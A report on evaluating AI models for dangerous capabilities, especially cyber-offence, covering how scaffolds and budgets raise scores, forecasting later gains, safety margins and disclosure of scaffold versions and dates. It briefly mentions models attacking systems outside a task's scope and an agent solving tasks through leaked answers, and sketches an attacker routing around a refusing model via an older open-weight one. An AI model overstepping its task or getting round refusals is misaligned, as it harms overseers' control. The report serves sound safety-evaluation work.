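In its August 2025 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's main reasoning version did about as well on hacking puzzles as an earlier model, o3, and solved none of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 was below its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, but added that better scaffolding could substantially increase performance.

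About a week later, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) announced that GPT-5 had doubled the performance of XBOW's agent. XBOW sells automated security testing, so these are a vendor's figures about its own product. The agent's pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%, and it broke into nearly twice as many live targets from a bug-bounty platform in the same time.

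The 55% came from a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini in the same scaffold that XBOW used for GPT-5. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-5 performed better in that scaffold than those models did, but not how much the scaffold added to GPT-5's performance. To measure that, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same tasks with a simple scaffold, or run OpenAI's tasks with its own scaffold. De Moor and Ziegler say they don't dispute OpenAI's assessment.

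They do offer one hint that OpenAI's tests missed something. They had benefited little from o3 on their platform, so GPT-5 and o3, which looked alike in OpenAI's tests, behaved very differently in theirs. But the scaffold may not be the reason. Pattern Labs, an outside company that tested GPT-5 for the same system card, also found it better than o3, so different tasks may have been enough to reveal the difference.

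OpenAI's card also includes a result that changed without a new scaffold. ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, had failed all 16 attempts at a simulated attack, but it succeeded once when OpenAI ran 30 trials. If the true success rate is one in 30, an agent has a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row. Someone who had switched scaffolds between the tests could easily have credited the new scaffold with the success.

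A new model soon made a bigger difference. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

### What a government tester found

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems and has less reason than a vendor to favour a particular scaffold. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two series of results on SWE-bench, the software repair benchmark. One uses the strongest model of the time in a simple ReAct loop, and the other uses the strongest model with the best scaffold that outsiders had built. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40%. Until then, even the newest model in a simple loop had not matched the best agent of the previous generation.

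The two series have since moved closer together. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or outsiders hadn't yet built good scaffolds for the newest models. The explanation matters for a safety test because today's scores should go out of date slowly if scaffolds have become less useful, whereas the newest models' scores are about to rise if good scaffolds for them just haven't been built yet.

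AISI also spent two weeks improving its own scaffold for cyber tests, changing the system prompt, the command-line tool and the way the agent handled long tasks. One leading model's success rate was nearly 10 percentage points higher than with the previous best scaffold. This is probably the cleanest measurement among these cases, because the model, the tasks and the 2.5-million-token limit stayed the same. AISI's description leaves some doubt about whether the scored tasks were fully separate from those used for tuning, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

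The better scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised scaffold needed, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make nearly eight times as many attempts. A scaffold can therefore make a model more dangerous without raising its highest score, because more people can afford to reach that score.

Token limits can also hide abilities. In later tests, AISI found that models solved around 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. AISI and Irregular also found that newer models gain more from bigger budgets than older ones do. Keeping the budget fixed in a re-test therefore matters most for recent models.

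AISI acknowledges that its results may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't use as much computation as it could, and doesn't always build a scaffold for the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions reports that third parties used scaffolds to reveal greater cyber capabilities than pre-release tests had measured.

### When stronger models write the scaffolds

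People built all of these scaffolds, which takes weeks of skilled work. If AI models can do that work, old results could become outdated sooner. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues asked one model (the builder) to write a scaffold for another (the target). The builder received 195 sample questions with answers and some code for calling the target. It could write prompts, rules or ordinary programs, test them on the samples and revise them. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of questions.

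In 57 of the 72 runs, the target was GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Eight models built the scaffolds, one of them at four levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 11 configurations. The target's average accuracy rose from 48.8% without a scaffold to 76.3% with one, and every run beat the baseline. With the best scaffold, built by GPT-5.5, the target reached 91.2%.

Stronger models wrote better scaffolds. GPT-5.4-mini gained 19 points from scaffolds it wrote for itself and 39 points from scaffolds GPT-5.5 wrote. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the scaffolds, the target model's score rose steadily from 71% at low reasoning effort to 86% at the highest. The models writing the scaffolds typically needed only about five rounds of testing.

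The tasks support only limited conclusions about dangerous capabilities. All 3,900 questions test "theory of mind", or reasoning about what others know and want. In a typical question, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, Ben moves them to a shelf, and the model must say where Anna will look first. Because such questions follow fixed patterns, a builder can write a program that tracks who saw what. In one of the four question sets, code and rules answered about 94% of the questions without using the target model.

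In one run, rules written by Opus 4.7 answered practically all the questions in all four sets. The score was 88%, but GPT-5.4-mini, the target model, contributed almost nothing to it, so the result measures how well Opus 4.7 can write a program for these puzzles. Nobody can write similar rules for breaking into an unfamiliar network or fixing a failed laboratory experiment, so the target would have to do much more of the work itself on those tasks.

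Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger target, gained less. Its average score rose 11 points, from 76% to 87%, almost entirely because of gains on the question set that was easiest to turn into code. Every AI builder's scaffold lowered its score on at least one of the four sets. People still did better than the AI builders overall. A hand-designed scaffold had raised GPT-5.4-mini to 93.9%, above the best result from any AI builder.

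If models can write good scaffolds, each new model may write better ones for models that a company tested a year earlier, which could undermine the company's claim to have ruled out a dangerous capability. The study didn't test this directly, since it didn't track how one target model performed with scaffolds from successive releases of builder models. But the large difference between weak and strong builders makes it plausible.

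Someone with access to a stronger model would usually just use it. An older model is more attractive if the stronger one refuses to help with an attack but will write a general-purpose scaffold that the older one can use. This is especially true if the older model's weights can be downloaded because, as AISI notes, users can cheaply remove its refusals and the developer can't fix the problem afterwards. The attacker would also need practice tasks with quick, reliable scoring, which hacking puzzles provide but most weapons research doesn't.

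### Weak first tests or later progress

A higher score on a later test can mean that the first test was weak (under-elicitation) or that scaffolds have since improved (later scaffold gain). The last column gives the more likely explanation for each case.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Time between | What else changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 5%, April 2024 | 100% with Naptime, June 2024 | 2 months | More attempts and steps | Mostly under-elicitation |
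| CyberSecEval 2, memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 16%, April 2024 | 76% with Naptime, June 2024 (55% without the shortcut) | 2 months | More attempts and steps; error detector | Mostly under-elicitation, partly a changed test |
| InterCode-CTF, published results | 40%, 2023; 29%, March 2024 | 95%, December 2024 | About 16 and 9 months | Models, puzzles, attempts | Unclear |
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o alone | 50% in ten attempts | 92% in five attempts, December 2024 | About 5 weeks | Longer attempts | Under-elicitation |
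| First hacking contest | About 50% expected | 95%, March 2025 | None (a forecast) | Scaffolds and models | Partly a poor forecast |
| GPT-5 in XBOW's platform | Similar to o3, August 2025 | 79%, August 2025 (vendor's figure) | About a week | Tasks, budget, scoring | Not measured |
| AISI cyber tests, one model | Previous best scaffold | Nearly 10 points higher, 2025 | 2 weeks | Nothing substantial | Under-elicitation |
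| Theory of mind, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8% | 76.3% on average, August 2026 | Same study | Code answered many questions | Mostly under-elicitation |

How to classify Naptime depends on what counts as available. Google hadn't released it when Meta published its results, so by a strict definition the whole rise came from a later scaffold. But Project Zero had been working on it since mid-2023, and debuggers, Python and repeated attempts were not new. A broader definition that counts these tools as available is more useful for judging testers, because Meta could have given them to the models. The same applies to InterCode-CTF, since researchers had published the ReAct method by March 2023, a year before Google DeepMind reported its 29%.

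None of these cases cleanly isolates the gain from later scaffolds. That would require a strong effort on the test date, followed by a new idea that raised the same model's score on the same tasks and budget. The best-known results that were later overtaken came mainly from weak first tests, and a few weeks of extra work before publication would have prevented much of the error. Companies therefore have very little evidence about how far later scaffolds will raise scores above those from a careful test.

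### The results nobody overturned

Researchers have good reason to publish when they raise a score from 29% to 95%, but they may not write a paper if five weeks of work on a benchmark gains only two points. They also tend to re-test results that look suspiciously low. Suppose teams re-test 20 old results, and five scores rise by 30 points while the other 15 don't change. If only those five are published, the average published gain is 30 points, but the average across all 20 is 7.5.

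The InterCode-CTF re-test by Turtayev and colleagues cites Naptime as a precedent. Petrov and Volkov, who helped write the re-test, cite both in their own paper. A reader of all three papers might overestimate how well established the pattern is, because the evidence comes from only two benchmarks.

Some less dramatic results have been published, such as METR's comparison of commercial coding agents with its own scaffolds and the test of 35 successive releases that Liu and Han cite. But both mainly concern software work.

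Secrecy biases the record in the other direction, since criminals and companies may keep their best scaffolds to themselves. The published cases therefore probably exaggerate the typical gain but could still miss the largest gains, which matter most for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

A fairer sample would start with old results chosen before anyone knew which would change. Testers would rerun the same models at fixed intervals with the best new scaffolds, keep the tasks and budgets constant, and publish every result. They would also repeat the original set-up each time as a control. Without such a sample, forecasts based on the famous cases will probably overestimate future gains for a well-tested model.

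## Estimating future scaffold gains in advance

To rule out a dangerous capability for the coming year, a developer has to allow for scaffolds that nobody has built yet. It could measure how much past improvements raised scores and assume that future ones will raise them by about as much. Researchers have tried this since 2023, first for all the ways of improving a finished model and later for agents in particular.

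### Measuring a scaffold in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews post-training enhancements, including prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Five extra points on a maths test may mean more or less than five on a coding test, so the paper converts each improvement into its "compute-equivalent gain", the extra training compute that would have had the same effect.

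Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and a scaffold raises its score to p\*. If a model without the scaffold would need compute C′ to reach p\*, the gain is

G = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that, on this test, the scaffold helps as much as training the model with five times the compute.

One of their examples is LATS, a scaffold that searches a tree of possible actions, tests the code the model writes and prompts the model to reflect on its failures. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. By common estimates, GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS needed no extra training, but it used much more compute to run. It considered five options at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each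 option, for a total of up to 80 calls.

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Some enhancements did not raise running costs, while others raised them a hundredfold or more. Many groups that could not afford to train a leading model could therefore improve one. The paper recommends testing with the best available enhancements, treating the result as a lower bound and keeping a safety buffer. The paper came out 16 months before OpenAI's promise about scaffolds.

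The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other papers, whose writers may have picked tests on which their methods did well. The estimates are also sensitive to the score gap between the models used for comparison. On one question-answering test, LATS scored 71 and ReAct scored 32. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points on that test with about ten times the training compute, so the 39-point difference implied a gain equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the two models had been 20 points apart, the same calculation would have given a factor of about 90.

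The measure doesn't work for many scaffolds. A model without tools can't run code or open a web page however much compute goes into its training, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for several of the scaffolds they reviewed, and suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead. Developers most need the measure for tests of hacking and AI research, but it is least useful there because those tests usually require tools.

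A compute-equivalent gain also doesn't measure how often new scaffolds appear, only how much one scaffold adds. Researchers working with SaferAI, a group that assesses risks from AI, tried to turn the gains into a trend over time, but their estimates were very rough. They concluded that the field needed new experiments, especially on how well enhancements combine. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining them brings diminishing returns. If two scaffolds both help mainly by making the model check its work, using both may be little better than using one. In the Naptime results, however, a better scaffold and repeated attempts added far more together than separately.

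### METR's measurements on GPT-4

In March 2024, METR measured gains directly by improving agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It tested them on 195 fairly easy tasks from twelve families, such as building a small web service, repairing a server and answering GAIA questions. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens.

METR first measured how much OpenAI's post-training had added. In the same basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points) and the June 2023 version solved 30% (±6). METR calculated a gain of 26 points from the unrounded scores, about as much as its best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo.

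METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It changed the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and had the model propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. The success rate rose by 8 points to 38% (±6), but the gain was not statistically significant.

The result is still useful because METR's scaffolds roughly followed its own progress over the previous year. The 8 points are therefore an estimate of how much a year of one team's scaffold work improved an unchanged model's score, which is close to what a developer needs to forecast. But METR started from a very simple scaffold, so some of the gain probably came from correcting under-elicitation. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could have been anywhere from about zero to 16 points, though using the same tasks for both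 probably narrows that range.

METR said its estimates could be too high or too low. It had chosen tasks likely to show differences between agents, which could exaggerate the gains. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and hadn't tried several obvious techniques, which could make the estimates too low. They could also be too low for dangerous capabilities, which the tasks weren't designed to test, because OpenAI might have done less to improve its models on them. METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

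METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, but AISI later found hacking tasks that newer models solved only with budgets of 10 to 50 million tokens. Developers also now train models to reason at length and work as agents, so the models need less help from scaffolds on familiar tasks. For a current model, METR's figure of 8 points may therefore be too high for software repair and too low for a long attack on a network.

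### Sorting failures by how easy they are to fix

METR also wrote guidelines for estimating what a model could do with moderate extra elicitation, without the tester having to do all that work. The tester starts with basic fine-tuning and the best available scaffold, improves the agent on a development set of tasks, and then scores it on a separate test set.

The guidelines sort the remaining failures by how easy they look to fix. A "spurious" failure, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the model's instructions, has a simple fix that would work on almost any task. A "real" failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. METR calls a failure a "tradeoff" when fixing it could cause other problems. For example, making an agent check every step would reduce mistakes but might use up its tokens.

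On the test set, testers must repair spurious failures or count them as successes. They leave real failures as they are, provided they made an honest attempt to fix that kind of failure on the development set. They can treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures. If an agent solves 12 of 50 test tasks, refuses five and fails another three because of a bug, its score rises from 24% to 40% when testers count those eight failures as successes.

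This corrects for some under-elicitation but does much less to account for later scaffolds. METR classes a failure as real if the tools that could fix it would be hard to identify or take a lot of work to build, though somebody may build them next year. If 10 of the 30 remaining failures happened because the agent lost track of a long task, a scaffold with better memory might raise the score from 40% to 60%.

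METR's guidelines cover future scaffold gains with a safety margin, which testers must declare to be large enough. Ideally, another team would later try to beat the score, and someone would compare the projection with what agents achieved. METR called its recommendations informed guesses, and it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures fall neatly into the guidelines' categories.

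### Forecasting scores from release dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted how future agents would score on three benchmarks. They used two steps. A straight line relates a leading model's release date x to its Elo rating z, which comes from people choosing between two models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena:

z = cx + d.

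An S-shaped curve then relates the rating to the benchmark score y:

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)).

The constants a, b, c and d are fitted to past results. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, because scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

The researchers compared six forecasting methods on 38 older models, fitting each method to earlier models and predicting the performance of later ones. The method based on Elo ratings had a typical error of about 9.5 percentage points. A method based on a combined score from several benchmarks did slightly better, but Elo ratings were available for more of the leading models.

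Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for simple and strong scaffolds to account for elicitation. Their simple scaffold had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use that model. The stronger scaffolds on public leaderboards often used more computation and instructions written for the benchmark. Both results already existed, so the 29-point difference shows how far a simple scaffold can fall short rather than how much scaffolds improve in a year.

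The researchers forecast that models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with simple scaffolds and 87% with strong ones in January 2026. They expected models with strong scaffolds to reach 90% around March 2026 (with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027) and models with simple ones to reach it in January 2028.

The forecast for strong scaffolds was somewhat too high for January but reasonable for 2026 as a whole. When Xu and colleagues analysed the public leaderboard for their 2026 paper, the leading entries scored 79.2%, about 8 points below the January forecast. This comparison is rough because the leaderboard data may not be from that month. Before the end of the year, Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5, using Claude Code, solved 95.1% of 391 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

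The forecast for simple scaffolds was far too low. On the same 391 tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 93.1% with the simple mini-SWE-agent, more than a year before the forecast date for 90%, though on a subset of the benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast could be too low because their method didn't account for models trained to reason at length. The forecasts for January put simple and strong scaffolds 33 points apart, but with Opus 5.5 the gap was 2 points. A developer that used the predicted gap as its allowance for better scaffolds would have allowed far too much for this model on software repair, where scores were already close to the maximum.

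The hacking forecasts show how an allowance could also be too small. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores of 55% with simple scaffolds and 66% with strong ones. They thought the gap was smaller than for software repair because people had put much less effort into improving Cybench scores. The same problem probably affects weapons tests. Few outsiders can work on them, so a small past gain may only mean that hardly anyone has tried to improve the scores.

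This kind of forecast also predicts how new models will do with the scaffolds of their time, while a safety test requires an estimate of how much an existing model will gain from later scaffolds. Because an old model keeps its release date, the equations predict the same score for it in 2027 as in 2025. To forecast later scaffold gains, researchers would need to add a term for the scaffold's date and fit it to repeated tests of the same models.

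### Turning an estimate into a safety margin

METR (2024) published an example evaluation protocol that a small team could run for a few million dollars. The protocol suggests a safety margin to cover improvements by the developer before the next test and improvements by outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights.

In percentage points, the calculation is simple. Let T be the threshold score, M the measured score, u the allowance for under-elicitation and g the expected yearly gain from later scaffolds. A rule-out claim can last for at most

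(T − M − u) / g years.

In the earlier example, T was 50%, M was 34% and under-elicitation was 7 points, which leaves 9 points for later scaffolds. At METR's central estimate of 8 points a year, the claim would hold for about 13 months. At 16 points a year, the upper end of the range, it would hold for less than seven months. The developer would have to choose between these figures using one experiment with a model from 2023.

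Percentage points can also be misleading because the same improvement adds fewer points near the ends of the scale. On the S-shaped curve, an improvement that raises one agent's score from 30% to 38% would raise a weaker agent's from 5% to only 7%. A developer that sees small gains at very low scores shouldn't assume later gains will also be small.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, instead expressed the margin as a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure of training compute that counts better training methods as if they were extra compute. Anthropic planned to test its models whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The buffer's main purpose was to let training continue safely during tests. But Anthropic also expected it to help if a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown,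 so that it would rarely need to withdraw one.

A fourfold increase leaves a factor of 1.5 in a sixfold buffer for everything else. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements were worth a factor of 3 a year. At that rate, the remaining 1.5 would last a little over four months, which is long enough for tests every three months but not for the six-month interval that Anthropic adopted in 2024, when it also dropped the buffer. This calculation is only illustrative, because it treats the fourfold growth and the later enhancements as separate, although effective compute already included some gains from fine-tuning.

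In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It couldn't make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observations and rough estimates.

Converting training compute into a test score is difficult. If a score rises by k points for every tenfold increase in compute, a sixfold buffer is worth about 0.78k points, which is 8 points if k is 10 and 31 points if k is 40. To know k, a developer has to predict how a more capable model will score before training it. Anthropic said it had no metric that could precisely estimate the effect of better prompts and scaffolds, so it measured these improvements in calendar time and required a new full assessment after six months' worth had accumulated.

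A developer can also build in caution by lowering the score that counts as dangerous. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. A lower threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't show whether the buffer is twofold, sixfold or twentyfold.

Anthropic thought its rough predictions posed minimal risk at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Smooth improvement with scale makes it easier to predict what a larger model will do. It is much weaker evidence about how much a new scaffold will add, since a single new tool can let a model do a task it couldn't do before.

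### When repeated tests can replace a long forecast

Testers stand in for the people who might misuse a model. If the testers have more skill, time and money than the likely attackers, and can use the same scaffolds, their best score is a reasonable upper estimate of what those attackers could achieve at the time of the test. For example, twenty specialists working full time for three months could stand in for a few amateurs, even if someone elsewhere could do better.

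A testing team can't do in advance all the research that others will do on scaffolds after the test. A year later, amateurs will be able to download the work of thousands of researchers. The developer therefore has to forecast the improvements or repeat the test as they appear.

Repeated tests make forecasting easier. At each test, the specialists can use everything published so far, just as the attackers can, so they keep their advantage in skill and time. The developer then only has to forecast gains up to the next test. If scaffolds add 8 points a year at a steady rate, the developer needs an allowance of 8 points for yearly tests but only 2 for quarterly ones.

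This works best for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can restrict it when a new test shows danger. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could use a smaller buffer if they also monitored how customers were enhancing a model and blocked risky uses. If the weights are public or stolen, the developer can't recall the copies when a later test reveals danger, so the original forecast has to hold for as long as people keep using them. The argument is also weak when attackers have more resources than the testers.

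Even for a model on the developer's servers, an allowance of 2 points a quarter is based on steady progress. If the whole year's 8 points come from one scaffold released in the second week of January, the allowance will be too small until the next test, at the end of March. The margin therefore has to cover the largest plausible jump between tests, which may be much bigger than the average gain and may not be predictable from past results. As Davidson and colleagues note, some enhancements work only once a model is large enough, so a technique that did nothing for last year's model could still make a large difference to this year's.

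## How to state a scaffold's version and date

A developer that plans to repeat a test has to record exactly what it did the first time. Outsiders need the same record to check whether a claim about the best available scaffold still holds. "Tested with state-of-the-art elicitation" doesn't specify the scaffold or the date. If a later test gives a higher score, readers can't tell whether the first test under-elicited the model or scaffolds have since improved. Ten details would usually be enough to tell, and most of them take a line or less.

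### The model, the scaffold and the budget

The statement should start with the exact model snapshot, a particular saved set of weights. A product name isn't enough, since OpenAI had two releases of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at the same time. If the scaffold calls other models, the statement should give their versions too. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a standard record for scaffolds that identifies the model in every role. Testers should also say which safeguards were on, since a later score might be higher only because the model refused less often.

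The scaffold's name and code version come next. Programmers usually keep code in Git, a system that gives each saved state of the code (a commit) an identifier calculated from its contents. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed reproducibility standard for research on agents, lists these identifiers for 50 collections of code. Anyone with the identifier can retrieve the same code years later if the collection is still online.

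A company could easily use one name, such as "our agent", for scaffolds that perform very differently. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports an experiment in which the model GLM-5.1 solved 52.5% of 100 software repair tasks with a minimal scaffold, and 65.5% with a version that also compressed the context, retried failed tool calls and checked its own work.

Prompts and tool definitions need their own entry because they often sit in settings files outside the main code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Gertler and colleagues recommend recording the tools the agent actually had, since it may not have had every tool the scaffold supports.

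The budget covers tokens, time and attempts, including any limits inside the scaffold. Claude Code, for example, stops a shell command after 120 seconds by default, though users can raise the limit to 600. A five-minute network scan would fail under the default limit and succeed under the higher one, even with the same total budget.

Testers don't have to record every setting. *AgentCompass* (2026), which describes software for running agent tests, separates settings that change an agent's behaviour from those that affect only how the tests run, such as how many run at once. Changing the second kind doesn't invalidate earlier results. This works when the budget is in tokens, but under a time limit, running many agents at once could slow each of them down and cause some to fail, so testers should record how many ran at once.

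### Three dates

The elicitation date is the last day a new scaffold could have entered the comparison. The run date is when the model attempted the tasks, and the publication date is when readers learned the result.

Suppose testers stop looking for scaffolds on March 1, run the tests in May and publish in July. An outside team then gets a much higher score with a scaffold released in April. A reader who knows only the publication date would think the testers had overlooked it. A reader who also knows the elicitation date, March 1, can see that the better scaffold came out after the search ended, but also that the testers' scaffold was already out of date when they ran the tests. Even if the testers worked carefully, the company may have been wrong to rely on their work in July.

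A commit can't replace the elicitation date. It helps show when programmers last changed their own scaffold, but not when they last looked at anyone else's. A team could fix a typo the day before a test without having checked for better scaffolds in a year.

Run dates matter most when the test uses the live internet. After publishing the *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, Anthropic found 11 cases in which its multi-agent system had solved a web-browsing problem in an unintended way. It blocked the leaked answers, reran those problems and lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. The new score therefore combines answers from at least two dates.

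Anthropic listed both scores in the card's changelog, so readers can see the change. *AgentWeave* (2026), a study of how models choose tools, follows a stricter rule. It keeps the original record frozen, gives any run with newer versions a new identifier, and counts that run as new evidence. The stricter rule suits safety tests better, because people may later need to know which score a company had when it decided to release a model.

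### How the testers chose the scaffold

The testers should name the alternative scaffolds they tried and give each one's score. Readers can then run any scaffold that was already public but that the testers didn't try. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* warns that disclosure may not prevent people from picking a scaffold to get the result they want. Companies usually want high scores on a leaderboard, but a company hoping to avoid expensive safeguards might prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability test. It could describe a weak scaffold in full detail and leave out a stronger one it had tried.

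Readers also need to know how the testers chose the best scaffold and which tasks they used to choose it. Choosing a scaffold on practice tasks and scoring it on separate ones avoids much of the winner's curse. Yao and colleagues divided their tasks into five groups for this purpose and repeated the process 20 times. Few companies could do that with long hacking tasks, but they can at least say how many practice tasks they used and how often they ran each one. The tasks need a version as well, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends, because repairing a broken task can raise a score without any change to the scaffold.

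The next detail to state is who the testers assumed could use the scaffold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives a sample description of a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. That is specific enough for a reader to judge whether the group could afford a new scaffold.

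Testers often know more about the failures than the score shows. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* analysed 6,390 transcripts of agent tests and found refusals and faulty tool use, as well as characteristic mistakes by the models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among AI developers, recommends sorting failures much as METR does, with a separate group for limits that only some attackers could overcome. Counting the easily fixed failures gives readers a rough idea of how far the score could rise with a little more work.

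The last detail to state is which change to the scaffold would put the result in doubt. This can often be worked out from the failures. If a company names the change in advance, it will find the change harder to dismiss when it happens. The company's rules for re-evaluation determine what it should do then.

### What existing guidance asks for

STREAM comes closest to covering these details. It scores a model report on 28 criteria, giving a full point, half a point or nothing for each. The information has to be in the report itself, so a link to another paper doesn't count. The other guidance has different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers carry out tests, and AISI's elicitation checklist guides the institute's own researchers. Gertler and colleagues want a record of any scaffold, not just those used in safety tests.

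In the table, the Forum's column covers its advice on measuring capabilities, and AISI's covers the institute's published summary of its checklist.

| Detail | STREAM | Frontier Model Forum | AISI | Gertler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Yes | Partly: test the released model or a very similar one | No | Yes |
| Scaffold name and code version | Partly: a description, or the name if it is open-source | No | No | Yes |
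| Prompts and tool definitions | Partly: methods, tools and, if possible, sample prompts | No | Partly: advice on designing them | Yes |
| Budget | Yes, for full credit | No | No | Yes |
| Elicitation date | No | No | No | No |
| Alternatives and their scores | Partly: major variations, or a statement that there were none | No | Partly: negative results as well as positive ones | No |
| How the testers chose | Partly: how they developed the prompts or scaffold | No | Partly: a baseline, a pilot study and no leaked test data | No |
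| Who has access | Yes: the type of attacker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixable failures | Partly: the effect of refusals | Yes | Partly: find and fix the worst | No |
| Change that would cast doubt | Partly: what would falsify the conclusions | Partly: when to reassess | No | No |

None of the four asks for an elicitation date. STREAM's sample text gives the time of a model snapshot to the second, but gives no version or date for the scaffold. For open-source scaffolds, STREAM accepts the name alone, although the code behind a name can change a lot in a few months. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may treat results as valid only for a limited time, because better prompts and tools can appear within months of a release. This is sensible, but the period needs a start date. If a result is valid for six months and the testers stopped looking for scaffolds four months before publication, the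 result has only two months left when it is published.

None clearly requires a list of rejected scaffolds either. STREAM calls for results under different safety-relevant conditions, and its sample table shows a score rising from 47.3% to 52.6% with additional scaffolding, then to 63.7% with larger limits and the best of five answers as well. A table like this would be very useful in a real report, but a company could meet the criterion by comparing a model with and without safeguards, and never mention which scaffolds it had tried. AISI has its researchers report failed experiments so that colleagues don't repeat them, which is a good habit but doesn't by itself make the results public.

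Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting tests of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, rather than whether it has a specific capability. The scaffold matters in these tests too. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI measured how readily its models attacked systems outside the scope of a task. The measured tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with a product's scaffold and system prompt.

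Official guidance doesn't set a standard way to describe a scaffold. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves scaffold design to other publications. Gertler and colleagues found documentation duties in the laws of the European Union, Colorado, South Korea and California, but no common format for describing a scaffold. They expect leaderboards and large customers to push for one, since both could refuse agents that lack a standard description. Neither has much influence over tests for weapons capabilities that a company runs in private.

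### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to replace the phrase "tested with state-of-the-art elicitation" in the system card for its model, Heron 3. The company, software and numbers in this example are invented.

> From September 1 to 9, 2026, we tested Heron 3 (snapshot 0814) with Fieldkit 2.3 (commit 7e41c9a; prompt and tool hashes appended). We considered scaffolds that were available by August 20 to five programmers with $50,000 and three months. On 60 practice tasks, Heron solved 23 with Fieldkit, 18 with Loopline 1.8 and 15 with a ReAct loop. On 100 other tasks, with five attempts per task and a limit of 10 million tokens and six hours per attempt, Heron solved 34. Solving 50 would indicate that it had reached our threshold. Eight of the failures happened after notes were lost, and these look fixable. A scaffold that keeps notes through context resets would put this result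 in doubt. We published this result on October 6.

The statement is about 110 words long. A reader could use it to interpret later events as follows.

| Detail | Later event | What the reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot 0814 | The company updates Heron 3 in November | The score belongs to the older weights |
| Fieldkit 2.3, commit 7e41c9a | Fieldkit 2.4 comes out | Which code changed since the test |
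| Prompt and tool hashes | The company adds a browser but keeps the version number | The tools are no longer those in the test |
| Five attempts, 10 million tokens, six hours | An outsider solves 52 tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt | The bigger budget may explain some of the gain |
| August 20, September 1 to 9, October 6 | A scaffold released on August 28 does much better | The testers didn't overlook it, but the result was out of date before the run began |
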